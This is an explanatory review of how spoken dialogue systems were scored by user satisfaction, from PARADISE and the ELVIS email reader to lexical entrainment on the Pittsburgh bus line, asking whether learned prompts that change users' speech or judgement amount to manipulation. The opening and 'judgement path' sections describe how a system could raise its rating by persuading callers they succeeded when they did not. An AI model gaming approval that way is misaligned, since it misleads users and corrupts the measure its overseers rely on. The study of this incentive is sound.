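# Changing the user to improve the metric: speech shaping in dialogue systems and the incentive to manipulate

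## How users came to score the systems they talk to

A spoken dialogue system is a program that carries out a task, such as giving train times or reading out email, by talking with a user. Since the 1990s, builders of these systems have commonly judged them by user satisfaction, which is the score a user gives after a conversation, usually the sum of several survey answers. That score can rise because the service improves, because callers start to speak in ways the system handles more easily, or because they come to judge the same service more kindly. Designers have long tried to influence how callers speak, a practice known as speech shaping. This looks like ordinary interface design when a person chooses the prompts, but it is less clear what to call it when a program learns which prompts raise the score. The same question applies to language models, which developers now train on their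 users' approval.

*Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system* (Danieli and Gerbino, 1995) includes a sample call to an experimental Italian phone line for rail travel, which shows the kind of problem early designers faced. The caller asked to go from Torino to Milano, but the speech recogniser, the component that turns sound into words, returned "Trento" for "Torino". The system asked whether the caller wanted to go from Trento to Milano, and the caller said no. It asked whether the caller wanted to leave from Trento, and the caller said no again. The system then asked where the caller wanted to leave from, and this time it recognised "Torino". It confirmed the two cities with two more yes-or-no questions.

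Errors like this were routine. In the first of two trials in 1993, the recogniser reached a word accuracy of 52.1%. How a system handles such errors depends on its dialogue strategy, the rules for what it asks next and when it checks what it has understood. Danieli and Gerbino ran two strategies on the same recogniser. The first, used in the call above, explicitly asks the caller to confirm what it has understood and requires a one-word answer. The second repeats what it has understood in its next question ("At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Roma?") and relies on the caller to object if it is wrong.

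Twenty paid novices got their information in 77.6% of calls with the explicit strategy and 51.0% with the other. Fifteen of the laboratory's own staff did so in 96.6% and 83.3% of calls. But the explicit calls took about twenty turns instead of eleven, and over five minutes instead of about three. Some of the extra length was useful, since only that version answered questions about train services. The two researchers had no way of putting success and length on one scale to decide which system was better.

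### The trouble with answer keys

The established way of scoring such programs couldn't settle it either. In an air travel project funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, evaluators gave every system the same recorded questions and compared the database rows it returned with a reference answer. *Beyond Class A* (Hirschman, Dahl and colleagues, 1990) describes the first round, which admitted only unambiguous sentences that made sense without context. Of 774 training sentences, 63% qualified. Another 19% depended on something earlier in the conversation, and these were harder to score this way. If a system wrongly reported that no flights leave Atlanta for Denver before eleven, and the recorded user then asked to see the cheapest one, the system would have nothing to choose from.

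A recording can't test a system's dialogue strategy. *Subject-Based Evaluation Measures for Interactive Spoken Language Systems* (Price, Hirschman and colleagues, 1992) gives the example of a user who says "I want to go to Dallas next Sunday". A system might ask for the departure city, tell the user to give both cities, or list every flight into Dallas. If the user then says just "Boston", the reply makes sense after a question about the departure city but is puzzling after a request for both. A recording made with one system is therefore of little use for testing another that would have asked something else. The evaluators dealt with this by leaving interactive dialogue out of the evaluation.

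Scoring against an answer key could mislead even on single questions. Polifroni, Hirschman and colleagues (1992), in *Experiments in Evaluating Interactive Spoken Language Systems*, describe a user who asked for a flight "by six seat airplane". The system took "by six" to mean before six in the morning, found no flights, and got full marks because the correct answer was also no flights. The score penalised a wrong answer twice as heavily as an admission of not understanding, and Price and colleagues warned that builders were adopting strategies that maximised the score but might not help a real user. The builders were tuning their systems by hand, without a learning algorithm.

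Tests with live users gave a different kind of evidence. Polifroni and colleagues had fifteen people solve travel problems with a cautious language parser and with a bolder one that answered on partial understanding. The bolder parser gave wrong answers to 18% of queries, compared with 1% for the cautious one, but its users solved 90% of their problems correctly, compared with 70%. The bolder parser also had the better official score. Price and colleagues wanted to go further by having users rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5, then seeing which of the automatic measures correlated with the ratings.

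### PARADISE

Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, built a whole method on that comparison. At the top of their scheme stands one objective, to maximise user satisfaction. What they were after was usability, and satisfaction ratings were its most widely used external indicator, as Walker, Litman and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Interactive Dialogue Systems* (1997), a companion paper. Two kinds of factor feed into satisfaction, task success and the costs of the dialogue:

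Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

Here κ (kappa) measures task success. Each cᵢ is a cost, meaning something in the dialogue that a designer wants less of, such as utterances, seconds, or "repair" utterances used to correct errors. The weights α and wᵢ set how much each factor counts. N puts the factors on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. For example, if calls average 38.6 utterances with a standard deviation of 18.9, a call of 23 utterances has a normalised length of −0.83.

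To compute κ, evaluators first write the task down as a list of values that must change hands. For the train service these are the departure city, the arrival city, the part of the day and the departure time. Each test user gets a scenario with known values, and the evaluators compare them with the values that system and user have actually exchanged by the end of the call. The route they took to get there doesn't matter, so two systems with quite different strategies can face the same test. Then

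κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

where P(A) is the proportion of values that match and P(E) is the proportion that would match by chance. A κ of 0 means no better than chance and a κ of 1 means complete agreement.

Walker and colleagues calculate κ for two hypothetical train systems, Agent A and Agent B, loosely modelled on the Italian ones. Each agent handles 100 calls with four values per call, or 400 values. Agent A gets 318 right, so its P(A) is 0.795. Agent B gets 236 right, so its P(A) is 0.59. To get P(E), they square each possible value's share of the 400 correct entries and add up the squares, which gives 0.079 for both agents. So κ is (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.777 for Agent A and (0.59 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.555 for Agent B. Pooling all four attributes inflates κ a little because it underestimates chance agreement. For the departure city alone, P(E) is 0.265 and Agent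 A's κ drops to 0.70.

The weights come from the users. In the paper's invented data, sixteen people each talk to one of the agents and rate it from 1 to 6. Multiple linear regression then finds the weights with which the measured factors best reproduce those ratings. Total length drops out of the equation, largely because it rises and falls with the number of repairs (the correlation is 0.91). What remains is

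Performance = 0.40·N(κ) − 0.78·N(repairs)

and this accounts for 92% of the variance in the ratings.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| κ over 100 calls | 0.777 | 0.555 |
| Mean repair utterances (8 users each) | 27 | 10.1 |
| Mean satisfaction, 1 to 6 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Mean performance | −0.44 | 0.44 |

Agent A conveys more of the information, but Agent B still scores higher. With so few users, the difference is only a trend (p < 0.07). Repairs weigh almost twice as heavily as success here, though no engineer chose that weighting. Other raters might have produced different weights, which the method could not detect. According to *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), *PARADISE* cannot distinguish between user groups. Walker and colleagues themselves urged caution about applying an equation to another system or task. They also pointed out that κ gives no extra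 credit for suggesting an express train over a local one.

One practical attraction was that builders needed the ratings only once. After they had the weights, they could predict satisfaction from the measured factors and stop asking users for it. Researchers still pair satisfaction with task measures in systems that came after the telephone ones. *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) applies the pairing to software developers' conversations with language models.

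### When the score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that have brought in more reward. In *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE*, Walker, Litman and colleagues (1998) proposed using the performance score as the reward, and illustrated the idea with ELVIS, a system for reading email over the telephone.

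The score arrives only when the conversation is over, so the method has to work out how much credit the earlier choices deserve. In slightly simplified notation, it uses this equation:

U(s) = R(s) + maxₐ Σ M(s, a, s′)·U(s′)

A state s is a point in the conversation, a is an action available to the system there, and s′ is a state that might come next. M(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, which the program estimates from logged dialogues. R(s) is any reward attached to the state itself, and U(s) is the state's long-run value. The final states get their values from the performance score. The program works back from them, recalculating until the values settle, and then picks for each state the action with the highest expected value.

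The user enters this equation twice, as part of M, the environment on which the system acts, and as the rater. The caller's habits of speech belong to M because what follows a question depends on the caller's words and the recogniser's output. The value of the final states depends on what users thought of their calls. Many textbook problems keep these roles separate. In chess, for example, no move changes what counts as checkmate. In a dialogue system, the caller forms an opinion of the system during the conversation that the system is steering.

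This overlap already existed when people used the score only to compare finished systems, but a designer had chosen those systems' prompts and could give reasons for them. A program that learns from reward keeps whatever action goes with a higher score, regardless of why the score is higher.

### Three ways to a higher rating

The most obvious way to get a better rating from the caller from Torino is to improve the service without changing the caller. The Italian laboratory did improve its recogniser. Danieli and Gerbino report that word accuracy later reached 82.6%, once the recogniser used linguistic models. With a better recogniser, the caller says the same sentence as before, the recogniser returns "Torino", the call goes more smoothly and the rating rises.

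On the *input path*, the system's action changes what the user says, the new wording is easier to recognise, the system performs better, and the rating rises. Ending a question with "Yes or No?" works this way, because the recogniser then has to tell apart two short words instead of a hundred city names. In the equation Walker and colleagues fitted to ELVIS and a train timetable system called TOOT, recognition accuracy was the strongest contributor to performance. They had no better recogniser to install, but they expected to raise accuracy by changing the system's behaviour, and cited a suggestion that reworded prompts could draw out replies that are harder to misrecognise. They presented this as ordinary engineering. In their equation, a given gain in accuracy raises the performance score by the same amount whether the recogniser has improved or the callers have changed how they speak.

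A telephone line that gave bus times to real passengers in Pittsburgh provides some evidence for the links of the input path. *Doing Research in a Deployed Spoken Dialog System* (Raux, Langner and colleagues, 2006) reports that task success on the line correlated strongly with recognition accuracy. The initiative style, meaning how far the system or the caller leads the conversation, affected both the system's performance and the users' behaviour. These findings don't, however, trace a single prompt all the way to a rating.

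On the *judgement path*, the service stays the same but the user's evaluation of it changes. Suppose the railway line opened every call with a warning that it often gets cities wrong. A caller who then answered five questions to settle two cities might feel that the call had gone rather well. That feeling would have raised the satisfaction score on the questionnaire Walker and colleagues used for ELVIS, because one of its questions was whether the system had worked the way the user expected.

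In both ELVIS and TOOT, users' belief that they had completed the task was a significant predictor of their satisfaction. For ELVIS, this belief displaced κ, the measure of actual success, in the equation that predicts satisfaction, and the two sometimes disagreed. By that equation, a system could score higher by persuading callers that it had found the right message, even when it had not. This is an inference from the equation, and the experiments did not test it.

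A single prompt can affect the rating in several of these ways at once. The yes-or-no question catches an error before it does any damage, narrows what the caller says next, and may also make the system seem careful (or stupid). The final rating doesn't separate these effects because it is a single number.

How much a program can gain through the judgement path depends on where its reward comes from. If it learns directly from fresh ratings, it gets the full benefit of putting callers in a better mood. If it learns from a fitted equation, as in the ELVIS illustration, a better mood doesn't raise the reward unless it changes something in the equation. The equation gives only partial protection, because one of its terms is the user's own report of having completed the task, and its weights come from earlier ratings. If a flattering prompt had happened to go with short calls when the researchers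 gathered those ratings, the regression would have attributed some of the flattery's effect to brevity.

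## How dialogue systems change the way people speak to them

A dialogue system can improve its metric through its input only if users change what they say. Designers had good reason to want this, because people phrase the same request in many ways. Someone who wants to get rid of a computer file may ask to delete, erase, drop or cancel it, and a program that recognizes only "delete" will miss the other three.

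*How to get people to say and type what computers can understand* (Zoltan-Ford, 1991) describes two ways to help a program understand its users. Developers can teach the program more phrasings, although users will always come up with another one, or they can get users to phrase things in fewer ways, either overtly or covertly. An overt restriction is a list of acceptable words or phrases that users have to learn. Critics found such lists cumbersome because ordinary synonyms make the permitted word harder to remember. A covert restriction works through the program's own output. If everything on the screen uses the same few words and sentence forms, users may borrow them, and error messages can correct the users who don't. Zoltan-Ford recommended covert restriction as good design and used the word "covert" without criticism.

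### Wording that users copy

Zoltan-Ford tried the covert approach on 48 adults who worked in Baltimore, including teachers, geologists, secretaries and professional musicians. None considered themselves experienced with computers. Each worked through 30 memos from imaginary colleagues, using an inventory program that supposedly understood everyday English. One memo reported that a warehouse shelf had collapsed and only one rust ashtray was left, so the participant had to correct the stock record.

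The system was an ordinary inventory program that didn't understand English, so a hidden experimenter read or listened to each request and typed in the matching command. Half the participants typed their requests, and the other half spoke into a microphone wired to a box labelled COMPUVOICE III, which contained some lights and lead weights.

Half the participants could word their requests however they liked. For the other half, the program acted only on requests in its own style, and nobody told them this in advance. An opening letter on the screen did warn everyone that the program might fail to understand a message and that they should then reword it. The program had four styles, which combined familiar ("enter") or less familiar ("input") vocabulary with conversational ("What do you want to do next?") or terse ("What next?") phrasing.

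The unrestricted half of the participants often copied the program, even though any wording would have worked. About 78% of their requests used the program's verb, but only about 35% matched its style completely, because people added a "please", left out a noun, or wrote "I would like to" where the program used "I want to". Terse phrasing was easier to copy. About half of the requests matched it fully, compared with about a fifth for conversational phrasing, and people who saw conversational phrasing got no closer to it with practice. Across all 48 participants, requests were also close in length to the program's messages, averaging 4.9 words with the conversational versions and 3.1 with the terse ones, compared with the program's 5.1 and 2.9. People copied the program to the same extent whether they spoke or typed, and whichever vocabulary they saw.

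Lexical priming means using a word so that the listener becomes more likely to use it, and the resulting convergence is called lexical entrainment. In *Lexical and Syntactic Priming and Their Impact in Deployed Spoken Dialog Systems*, Stoyanchev and Stent (2009) looked for this effect in 2,184 calls from real passengers to Let's Go, the Pittsburgh bus information line. For two months the system used four different wordings to ask about places and confirm the answers, and nothing else about it differed between them. The destination questions followed the same patterns as the departure questions shown here.

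| Question about departure | Confirmation | Callers' share of "leaving" (against "leave") | Replies with a recognised arrival place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where are you leaving from? | Leaving from X, is this correct? | 74.5% | 72.2% |
| Where are you leaving from? | From X, is this correct? | not analysed | 77.4% |
| What is the place of your departure? | X, is this correct? | 61.3% | 74.5% |
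| Where do you want to leave from? | You want to leave from X, is this correct? | 43.0% | 82.0% |

When the system used neither verb form, callers who used the verb preferred "leaving" to "leave". Hearing "leaving" strengthened that preference, and hearing "leave" reversed it. The same happened with "going" and "go", where the share of "going" fell from 84.4% when callers heard "going" to 46.5% when they heard "go". The system also identified the arrival place more often when it used "go" than when it used "going" (82.0% against 72.2%). Stoyanchev and Stent concluded that designers can word prompts to guide callers towards speech that helps the task succeed.

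But the callers' change of verb can explain only a little of that ten-point gap. Fewer than one in forty replies to a question about places contained any of these verbs, since most callers just named the place. Even if the right verb form had fixed every one of those replies, the rate would have risen by only about two points. The last wording may have helped by changing something else about how callers answered, which the counts of verbs and prepositions didn't capture. The rate also counts any place the recogniser returned, even if the caller had named a different one. For departure places, the differences between the wordings were smaller and not statistically significant.

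These counts all came from the recogniser's output, including its errors. A follow-up, *Concept Form Adaptation in Human-Computer Dialog* (Stoyanchev and Stent, 2009), used hand transcripts of a sample of about 150 calls to examine how callers gave the time. When a caller named a departure time, the system deliberately asked for confirmation of a different, similar-sounding time, so that the caller had to give the time again after hearing the system's version. In one set of calls, the system always said "a.m." or "p.m.". Before hearing this, callers used that form for 25% of the times they gave. The share rose to 49% in the first reply afterwards and was 63% over all of the later replies. When the system instead gave bare times such as "ten thirty", the share of times with "a.m." or "p.m." fell from 30% to 21%.

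When the system said "in the morning" or "in the evening", the share of callers who used the same form stayed at 4% to 5%. Stoyanchev and Stent suggest that callers may have found this form too long, or doubted that the system would recognise it. They also noticed that some callers happened to use a form before the system did, so the system seemed to be following them. These callers kept their form in 81.8% of cases, compared with 37.5% for callers who had heard a different one. The difference was highly significant, though there were only 81 such replies in total. A system could therefore encourage a convenient wording by repeating it when a caller happens to use it.

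Parent and Eskenazi (2010), in *Lexical entrainment of real users in the let's go spoken dialog system*, fitted a regression model to a year of hand-transcribed calls to the same bus line and concluded that callers adapt their vocabulary to the system's. When they then changed the system's vocabulary, the distribution of callers' words changed with it, which suggests that callers and the system didn't share words simply because both were talking about buses. Common words caught on more often than rarer or less natural ones, according to Bergqvist, Manuvinakurike and colleagues (2020), in *Nontrivial Lexical Convergence in a Geography-Themed Game*.

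If a dialogue system recognises some words better than others, it can be designed to steer users towards those words. *Automated two-way entrainment to improve spoken dialog system performance* (Lopes, Eskenazi and Trancoso, 2013) describes a procedure that decides during a conversation, based on how well the system is performing, whether to adapt to the user's words or try to change them. It normally adopts the user's words, but if it finds that a word is hurting performance, it proposes another for the user to adopt. In tests on two systems, the estimated rate of dialogue errors fell by 10% and the average number of turns by 6%, both in relative terms (an error rate of 30%, for example, would fall to 27%). These combined figures don't show how much of the improvement came from adapting to users and how much from changing the words they used.

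### Rejecting other wordings

In the restricted half of Zoltan-Ford's experiment, one participant asked what the company was charging for small waste paper baskets. The program replied that it didn't understand and asked whether the participant needed to "input, alter or retrieve an item". The participant answered, "I need to retrieve an item", and the program asked which one. Later, the program rejected "I wish to input a new item" but accepted "I need to input an item".

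Restricting users' requests was far more effective than example alone. About 90% of the restricted group's requests matched the program's style, compared with 35% of the unrestricted group's. For the restricted group, Zoltan-Ford counted only the first attempt at each task, because the program forced every task to end in a match. By the last ten tasks, about 95% of those first attempts matched in the conversational version and 97% in the terse one.

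Restricted participants struggled mostly at the start. The program rejected an average of 10.54 messages from each of them, about 18% of everything they sent. People who had to learn the conversational style had 2.78 times as many rejections as those who had to learn the terse one, because a longer phrase gives more chances to get a word wrong.

Satisfaction followed a different pattern from conformity. Both groups' attitudes to computers improved on most of Zoltan-Ford's 15 scales, including how simple, cooperative and calming computers seemed. But only the unrestricted group became more satisfied or came to see computers as more flexible. The restricted group was slightly satisfied both before and after the session. The comparison over time is loose, because the first questionnaire was about computers in general and the second was about the program people had just used.

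Zoltan-Ford's experiment compared the restricted group with an unrestricted group whose requests were interpreted by a human, which no company could have shipped in 1991. Designers at the time had to choose between a limited program that taught people its language and one that left them to guess. The experiment gives no satisfaction figures for that choice. It does suggest that people prefer being understood to being trained, and Zoltan-Ford concluded that the more variety a program can accept, the more satisfied its users will be.

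Ostrand, Ferreira and Piorkowski (2023), in *Rapid Lexical Alignment to a Conversational Agent*, measured how much rejection adds when people have already heard the system's word. They had 120 students order office supplies through a simulated agent. The agent first asked for a series of items, using the less common of two acceptable names, such as "sofa" for something most people call a couch. Then the student had to order the same items by typing their names. A control group of 30 never saw the agent's names and used the less common one 21.7% of the time. The other students fell into three groups of 30:

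- If the agent understood both names, students used its name 66.5% of the time.
- If it understood the other name half the time, at random, they used its name 72.2% of the time.
- If it understood only its own name, they used it 76.4% of the time.

Hearing the word added about 45 percentage points, and strict rejection added only another ten. Ostrand and colleagues think people start such conversations assuming that the machine understands little, so they choose words it has shown it can recognize. Simple repetition is a less likely explanation, because an average of seven other items came between seeing a name and having to supply it, and the three groups differed.

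Rejection made a much bigger difference in Zoltan-Ford's experiment, probably because participants there had to reproduce a whole phrase. Her unrestricted users picked up the program's verb about as readily as the students picked up "sofa". They were much less likely to pick up the rest of the sentence, and the error messages had most of their effect there.

### Telling users what to say

The overt approach is to teach people the machine's language before they start. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a simplified spoken language called Speech Graffiti. A caller to a film information line would say "Theater is Showcase North Theater", then "Genre is drama", then "What is title?". *Shaping User Input in Speech Graffiti* (Tomko and Rosenfeld, 2006) describes an earlier study in which people who mastered the language got answers more efficiently, and were more satisfied, than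 with a system that accepted ordinary English. But six of the 23 participants never learned it well enough and found the experience very frustrating. Some had gone through the tutorial and said they understood, then forgot what to say as soon as the conversation began.

Tomko and Rosenfeld tried to teach callers the Speech Graffiti language during the call, without explicit instruction. The standard system confirmed a request by repeating just the value, for example "drama". The new version repeated the request in full Speech Graffiti form, in the hope that callers would copy it. It also accepted many ordinary English requests that the standard version would have answered with an error beep.

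The experiment had 29 participants, all new to Speech Graffiti and without significant programming experience. They had forty minutes to find answers to 15 questions about films and theatres in Pittsburgh, and the task sheet encouraged them to use their own words. In the standard version, 64.6% of what they said was in correct Speech Graffiti, compared with 63.8% in the shaping version, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.90). Participants completed more tasks on average with the shaping version (10.6 against 8.1), but neither this difference nor the difference in satisfaction was significant.

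Tomko and Rosenfeld's explanation is that ordinary English now worked. A caller who asked what was showing at the Manor got an answer, which did more to keep the caller speaking ordinary English than the confirmation did to change how the caller spoke. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the students in Ostrand and colleagues' experiment copied the agent even when it understood both words. Swapping "couch" for "sofa" takes no effort, while "What is title?" is a strange thing to say. The confirmations also modelled statements ("theater is..."), which callers managed fairly well, and the most common problem was that callers kept asking questions in ordinary English.

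The result is also hard to read as a plain failure of priming, because the shaping version changed two things at once. It gave fuller confirmations and accepted more kinds of request. The standard version gave callers a reason to conform by rejecting everything else, yet callers to the shaping version conformed just as often without that pressure. The fuller confirmations may have done nothing, or they may have made up for the missing pressure. The experiment didn't include a version that accepted the extra kinds of request but kept the short confirmations, which would have settled this.

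Tomko and Rosenfeld planned to be more explicit in their next version. If a caller asked what was showing at the Manor, the system would say "I think you meant" and then restate the request in Speech Graffiti. This approach is somewhere between covert and overt restriction. Callers wouldn't have to learn a list beforehand, but they would almost certainly notice that they were supposed to speak differently.

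Designers face the same choice over how loudly or quickly people speak. Loud, long or high-pitched utterances are harder for a recogniser, and a system can respond by saying "Please speak more quietly" or by lowering its own voice and hoping that the caller does the same. Levitan (2013), in *Entrainment in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, proposed to test these two methods against each other, along with a combination in which the system makes the request in a quieter voice. The second method doesn't interrupt the conversation, but Levitan points out that it loses this advantage if the change in the system's voice is too extreme, and so planned to start with slight changes and increase them only until callers responded. Levitan also describes earlier work by Lopes and others in which the researchers removed words that the recogniser often got wrong from the prompts, and callers then stopped using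 them.

### Narrow questions

A system can also limit what people say by asking for one thing at a time. This is called system initiative; in mixed initiative, the user may also lead. A caller asked "Where are you leaving from?" will usually name a place, whereas "How may I help you?" allows almost any answer. The caller doesn't need to know the system's vocabulary, because the specific question makes most other replies irrelevant.

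In Zoltan-Ford's transcripts, one participant from the unrestricted group asked in a single sentence to change the amount on hand for Gregg steno books to zero. One from the restricted group made the same request in four messages: "Change product", "Gregg steno books", "Amount on hand" and "Zero". The program had prompted the participant for each of the last three. Restricted participants worked step by step more often than unrestricted ones, and people who spoke did so more often than people who typed. The program would also have accepted the longer request from restricted participants if it was in the right style, so some of them seem to have preferred being prompted for each step.

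Short replies are easier for a machine to handle, but the user has to give more of them. Stoyanchev and Stent report that earlier studies found recognition more accurate when the system accepts only what it has just asked for, but tasks quicker and more often successful when callers may say more. In the Italian rail trials, the stricter strategy was also slower, but it succeeded more often. The recogniser in those trials made many errors that the extra checking could catch. The better style therefore depends on the recogniser and the caller. Designers usually chose the style in advance, though a program can also learn which to use from users' ratings.

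### How long the changes last, and whether users notice

People start copying a dialogue system almost at once. In Ostrand and colleagues' experiment, the students were already copying the agent in the first third of the session, and they copied it no more in the last third than in the first. The bus callers, however, used the a.m./p.m. form more often over the rest of the call than in their first reply after the system had used it.

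In both cases, the system kept using its own words. Bergqvist and colleagues tested what happens when it stops. They had 32 people each play a ten-minute game, describing where countries were on a map to an agent called Nellie, which a researcher secretly controlled. For the first four countries, Nellie avoided location words while the researcher noted which ones the player used. For the next four, Nellie asked questions using the alternative, so a player who had said "above Italy" might hear "Is it to the west of Hungary?". Nellie then avoided location words again.

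Players kept using some of the new words after Nellie stopped, but largely dropped others. "Borders" rose from none of the players' location words to 31% while Nellie was using it, and was still at 26% afterwards. "Next to" rose from 1% to 28%, then fell back to 5%. Among players whom Nellie steered towards compass directions, use of them rose from 15% to 53% during the steering and to 65% afterwards. Players steered towards "left" and "above" showed no significant change. Bergqvist and colleagues had expected it to be hard to get players to adopt compass directions, since the players said they used them less in daily life. They suggest that people keep a new word if it suits the subject better than their old one, as compass directions suit a map. Each group had only six to ten players, and the researchers call for a larger study.

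None of these experiments followed people from one conversation to the next. Levitan listed durability among the measures of success for the proposed tests, but defined it as whether people return to their old way of speaking later in the same conversation.

Zoltan-Ford asked participants whether they had noticed adapting their language. Most said they had used the program's words on purpose, because this was easy and they were fairly sure the program would understand them. A few said they were "afraid that it wouldn't work otherwise". The restricted participants did not feel hampered. They thought it reasonable for a computer to need some consistency, and they compared it to learning how to talk with another person. Many participants were therefore aware of adapting, although nobody had told the restricted half that the program would reject everything else. The bus line experiments did not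 include interviews, so it isn't clear whether callers who switched from "leaving" to "leave" knew they had done so. A single change of verb form is probably much harder to notice than a series of error messages.

### Adapting to assistants over months

The best evidence on people who use a system for longer than one session comes from a commercial assistant. In *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023), Xiu, Cheng and colleagues, mostly from Apple, followed 5,000 smartphone users over six months. They scored each request by its perplexity, which measures how unexpected its wording is to a statistical model of language. "What is the weather" scores 3.3, and "When is the rain supposed to start again" scores 19.5. In their first month, new users' requests had 30% higher perplexity than those of existing users. The gap gradually closed over the following months.

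Some of these people had learned what the assistant could handle, and others had stopped using it. The assistant was nearly three times as likely to give an unhelpful answer to an unusual request as to a typical one. Users who dropped out within about a month had an average perplexity of 10.6, compared with 7.5 for those who stayed, so the overall average would have fallen even if nobody had changed how they spoke. Xiu and colleagues consider both explanations plausible and don't estimate how much each contributed.

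When dissatisfied people leave, a survey of the remaining users will overstate satisfaction. Suppose that 60 of 100 users are satisfied and all of them return, while only 70% of the other 40 do. The next survey then reaches 60 satisfied users and 28 dissatisfied ones, so satisfaction appears to be 68%. Xiu and colleagues use an error of this size as their illustration. It belongs to neither the input path nor the judgement path, because the score rises through a change in who is giving it. The illustration assumes a gap of 30 percentage points in return rates, but in the team's own data, an unhelpful answer lowered the chance of a user returning by at most 3.2 points, about a day later. A gap of that size would raise measured satisfaction from 60% to about 61%. The error could still be larger for people who have had many bad experiences.

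People also adjust how they write before a system has had much chance to influence them. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared messages that customers sent to human agents with messages that customers sent to chatbots built on language models, mostly from the start of the conversation. Another language model scored the messages. Those sent to humans scored 14.5% higher on politeness and 5.3% higher on grammar, with no significant difference in how informative or clear they were.

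Zhang and Yu responded by adapting the model to the customers, the first of Zoltan-Ford's two remedies. They trained a model to identify what customers wanted, using messages to human agents and versions of those messages rewritten to be blunter or more polished. Its accuracy on real chatbot messages was 2.9% higher than that of a model trained on the original messages alone, a modest gain that required no change from customers. Accuracy fell when they trained on only the blunt versions, or when they rewrote customers' messages in a more formal style before giving them to the model.

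If people copy machines mainly because they expect to be misunderstood, they should do so less as machines get better at understanding them. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, offers some support for this from real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages. Blevins measured how much more often a word appears in a reply when the previous message contained it than in replies generally. For a set of common English nouns, the difference averaged 14 percentage points for ChatGPT's users and between 10 and 13 points in two collections of conversations between people. For small grammatical words, users' scores also fell within or close to the range for conversations between people. People were copying ChatGPT about as much as they copy each other, and Blevins suggests that once a machine is fluent enough, people follow their usual conversational habits with it.

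This measure detects copying from one message to the next, so it could miss the slower learning that Xiu and colleagues observed. The conversations are also with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. ChatGPT copied its users much more than they copied it. Its score for the English nouns was 44 points, about three times theirs, and it copied more than they did in all eight languages.

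## A learning system that chose directive prompts from user ratings

Designers decided in advance how most of the systems described so far would steer their users. Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, let ELVIS, the telephone email reader, learn part of this from users' ratings. The main choice was whether to tell callers what to say or leave it up to them, and ELVIS learned to tell them.

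### The options

With system initiative, ELVIS announced how many new messages there were and told the caller to say "Read", "Summarize" or "Help". If the caller said "Read", it asked whether to select by sender, subject or order of arrival. If the caller chose sender, it asked which one. With mixed initiative, it said only that it had the caller's mail, and the caller could reply "Read me my messages from Kim". In this mode, it made suggestions only when the caller fell silent or the recogniser had trouble. In Walker's examples, the caller needed four utterances to reach the right message with system initiative and two with mixed initiative.

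The designers also wrote three ways to respond when several messages matched a request. ELVIS could start reading the first message, list only the subjects, or list the subjects and tell the caller exactly what to say to hear each message. To summarise a folder, it could use both sender and subject, use whichever of the two suited the folder, or ask the caller which to use.

A policy specifies which option to use in each situation. For learning, Walker reduced each situation to four facts: whether ELVIS knew the caller's name, which initiative style it was using, how far the caller had got with the assigned tasks, and whether the caller wanted to read or summarise. That left 18 states and 1,062,882 possible policies.

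Seventy-three people then made three calls each, for 219 training calls in total. Each call involved two small tasks, such as finding the time and place of a meeting in a message from Kim. ELVIS varied its options across these calls to collect data on every option. After each call, the user filled in a web form that asked whether they had completed the task and how satisfied they were, on a scale from 8 to 40.

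### The fitted reward

Walker fitted a PARADISE equation to these calls and made it the reward:

Performance = 0.27·Comp + 0.54·MRS − 0.09·BargeIn% + 0.15·Rejection%

- Comp is 1 if the user believed they had completed the task and 0 if not.
- MRS is the mean recognition score. Researchers compared recordings with the system's logs to see how much of each request ELVIS had understood. "Read my messages from Kim" contains two concepts, so ELVIS scored 0.5 if it caught only "read". The score also takes rejections into account.
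- BargeIn% measures how often the user interrupted ELVIS, relative to the length of the call.
- Rejection% measures how often ELVIS said that it hadn't understood, again relative to the length of the call.

Walker normalised the four measures, which together account for 39% of the variance in satisfaction. The equation did about equally well on calls that weren't used to fit it. But the reward left out more than half of what made some calls more satisfying than others.

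Users also wrote down the information they obtained, but Walker relied on their belief about whether they had completed the task, which had predicted satisfaction better than κ in the team's earlier work. ELVIS therefore got full marks on this term even when a caller wrote down the wrong meeting room but felt sure it was right.

Recognition has twice the weight of perceived completion. This makes sense because one survey question asked whether ELVIS understood what the user said, and another asked whether the user knew what they could say at each point. Recognition depends partly on how users speak, so the system could raise the largest term in its reward by changing how they speak.

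The positive weight on rejections is surprising, since few people enjoy hearing that a machine hasn't understood them. In *Learning Optimal Discourse Strategies in a Spoken Dialogue System*, a thesis on the same system, Fromer (1998) found a positive weight in a similar equation and called it "nonintuitive", suggesting that it might reflect a trade-off with other terms or that rejections might have worked like help messages. The second explanation fits the way ELVIS phrased rejections. After failing to understand an answer, it might remind the caller of the options by asking, "Do you want to select messages by sender, subject or in order of arrival?"

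The positive weight may also have a statistical explanation. It describes what happens when rejections rise while the recognition score stays the same. Because that score already includes rejections, the weight may just offset part of a penalty. Or, among calls with equal recognition scores, users may have preferred those in which ELVIS admitted its failures to those in which it acted on wrong guesses.

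Whatever the cause, the sign didn't determine which initiative style won. Rejections were twice as frequent with mixed initiative, so this term favoured it. Walker, Fromer and Narayanan (1998), in *Learning Optimal Dialogue Strategies*, had also used an earlier reward with no rejection term and a penalty for long calls, and system initiative still won. The sign would matter more for a program that could choose when to reject an utterance. ELVIS used a fixed rule for that, but a program that controlled rejection might have rejected utterances it had understood.

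### What the program learned

Walker used Q-learning to turn call scores into a policy. Q-learning works back from the final scores as described earlier, but gives each option in a state its own value. For example, if an option leads half the time to a state worth 0.6 and half to a state worth 0.2, its value is 0.4. The program calculated these values after all the training calls were over, so ELVIS didn't learn during a call.

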